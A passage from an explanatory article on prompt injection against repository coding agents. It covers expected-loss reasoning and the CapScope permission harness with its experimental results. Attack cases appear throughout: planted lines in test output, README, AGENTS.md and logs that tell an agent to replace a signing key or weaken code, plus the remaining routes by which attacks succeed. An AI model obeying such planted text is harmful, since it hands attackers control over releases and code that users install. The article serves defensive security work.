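A second agent reads the same items with the same model but holds the credentials for publishing the project's releases. If a malicious release causes $5 million in damage, also an invented figure, the expected loss is about $3,450 a year. That is 100,000 times the first agent's expected loss, because the second agent can do more.

The release agent's expected loss of $3,450 a year, which many companies would accept, assumes that attackers pick projects at random. But an attacker has far more to gain from a release agent than from one that labels issues. Suppose one attacker a year writes a hostile log useful enough that a maintainer copies it to where the release agent will read it. The agent would then read one hostile item a year instead of 0.0036, and its expected loss would rise to $950,000. One hostile item a year would raise the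 labelling agent's expected loss to $9.50.

An average attack rate hides this because attacks concentrate where the damage is greatest. Imagine 1,000 projects, of which ten have a release agent and the rest have a labelling agent. Attackers get ten hostile items in front of these agents in a year. If they choose projects at random, the total expected loss is about $95,000. If they send all ten items to release agents, it is $9.5 million, even though the attack rate is the same. Real attackers fall somewhere in between, though the attacks in the census did cluster on a few well-known organisations.

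The estimate also doesn't account for who is harmed. Much of the damage from a malicious release falls on the people who install it, who had no say in the operator's decision to accept the risk.

An operator has much more control over the damage an attack does than over how often a model complies, and she can't choose her attackers. If the agent only drafts releases and a person publishes them, an attack succeeds only when that person also misses it. If that happened one time in five, the $950,000 loss would fall to $190,000, which is still a lot for a project that assumed attacks were too rare to matter. If the agent's task doesn't involve releases, taking away its release credentials eliminates this loss without affecting its work.

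The first position is therefore reasonable for an agent whose worst mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. "Attacks are rare" is a weak argument for an agent with valuable powers, because those powers attract attackers.

### Permissions that repository text can't change

The second version of the approach starts with those powers. CapScope is a harness, the program that runs a model and carries out the actions it requests. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, designed it for sessions that a developer starts. They trust only the developer's request, her private settings and the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. They treat everything else as untrusted, including source code, AGENTS.md and command output, so a maintainer's comment in the code has no more authority than a stranger's.

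The agent still reads this material and can use it to do its work, but can't gain permissions from it. CapScope enforces this in four steps:

1. Before the agent opens a file, a language model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed set of permissions, the ceiling for the whole task.
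3. When the main agent hands part of the work to a subagent, it proposes permissions for that subagent. The harness drops any that exceed the ceiling.
4. Before every action, the harness checks the permissions of the particular agent that requested it and refuses anything they don't cover.

Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect (reading, writing or executing a command) and φ is a test of the action's details, such as "the file is inside the folder `src`". The harness carries out an action t with details a only if the agent's set of permissions Σ contains a pair (e, φ) such that t has effect e and φ(a) is true. For commands, φ checks each part separately, so permission to run the test suite doesn't extend to a second command added to the end.

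The harness keeps Σ in its own memory, outside the conversation, where the model can't read or change it. This partly solves the problem Dabirsiaghi found, in which an agent's summary of its session recorded a stranger's words as the user's approval. With CapScope, the model might still treat the false approval as real, but the harness never consults the summary, so the agent's permissions stay the same.

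Bouras and colleagues give an example in which a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. One subagent runs the tests, and another edits the code. The test output contains a planted notice telling the agent to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file with one the attacker knows. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow this edit, because fixing the tests requires changing source files. CapScope gives write permission only to the subagent that edits the code, so the harness blocks the edit if the subagent that ran the tests attempts it.

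### What CapScope stopped and what it cost

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. Each run had an injection in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file (reusable instructions for agents), a comment in the source code, or the test output. They tried every combination with four sets of permissions, three times each, for a total of 300 runs. All used Qwen3.5-Flash, and no person was available to approve anything.

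| Permissions | Runs in which the attack took effect, of 75 | Bugs fixed, of 75 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for each task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference. It covered familiar dangers, such as reading password files or deleting folders, while the attacks involved ordinary actions like running one of the project's own scripts. A policy written for the task helped somewhat, but separate permissions for each subagent produced most of the improvement.

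The model was no harder to fool with CapScope, and it tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs. Limiting damage without relying on the model's resistance is useful when an operator doesn't know how well a model resists injection or expects to change models, though the experiment covered only one model.

CapScope fixed four fewer bugs than the unrestricted agent and the same number as the task-wide policy. Seven of its runs counted as failures. In two, the initial prediction left out a file that the fix needed to change. In two more, the subagent running the tests found the right correction but couldn't write it, and the workflow didn't pass the job to the subagent that could. The other three fixed the bug but ran past the 15-minute limit.

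The larger drawback was slower runs. The mean run time was more than double that of the unrestricted agent, although a few very long runs raised it and the median was 208 seconds. Part of the delay came from the attacks, because the model often repeated a request that the harness had refused. An author filter could save some of that time by keeping hostile text away from the model, so an operator has reason to use one alongside the harness's restrictions.

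These were small repairs. Predicting which files the agent needs would be much harder before a large reorganisation of a project's code, and a cautious prediction would interrupt the work more often. CapScope can prompt the developer to approve a missing permission, but the experiment doesn't show how often she would have to do this or how carefully she would read the requests.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. A subagent may receive broader permissions than its job needs, or the injected text may influence which permissions the main agent proposes for the subagent. In both cases the harmful action has to fall within the ceiling for the task.

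CapScope also doesn't keep files secret. Commands that search or list files can reach outside the folders an agent has permission to read, and a permitted test command may run any code that the tests load. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend adding a sandbox, which isolates the whole process much as GitHub's container does.

For the pasted log, the main advantage of limiting the agent's permissions is that it doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the hostile line. The agent has the same permissions whether it reads the line in the outsider's issue, the maintainer's comment or another AI system's summary. If the agent follows the line and tries to add a new signing key to an unrelated file, a sufficiently narrow permission will stop it. But if the line leads the agent to remove a length check from the function it is repairing, the edit is within its permissions, and only a test or a reviewer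 can catch it.

The design also relies on the request coming from an insider, such as a maintainer who asks for a particular fix. An agent that automatically implements every new feature request, as the Kings_Herald agent does, takes its task from an outsider. Its operator would have to write a general rule in advance about which files such requests may affect, and a rule broad enough to allow unknown features would stop fewer attacks.

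CapScope is also vulnerable when a trusted request contains pasted outside text. If the maintainer pastes the log into her request, the model that predicts the permissions reads the hostile line before the permission ceiling is set, and the line could lead it to allow a file or command that the repair doesn't need. She can avoid this by describing the crash herself and letting the agent read the log from a file, which CapScope treats as untrusted.
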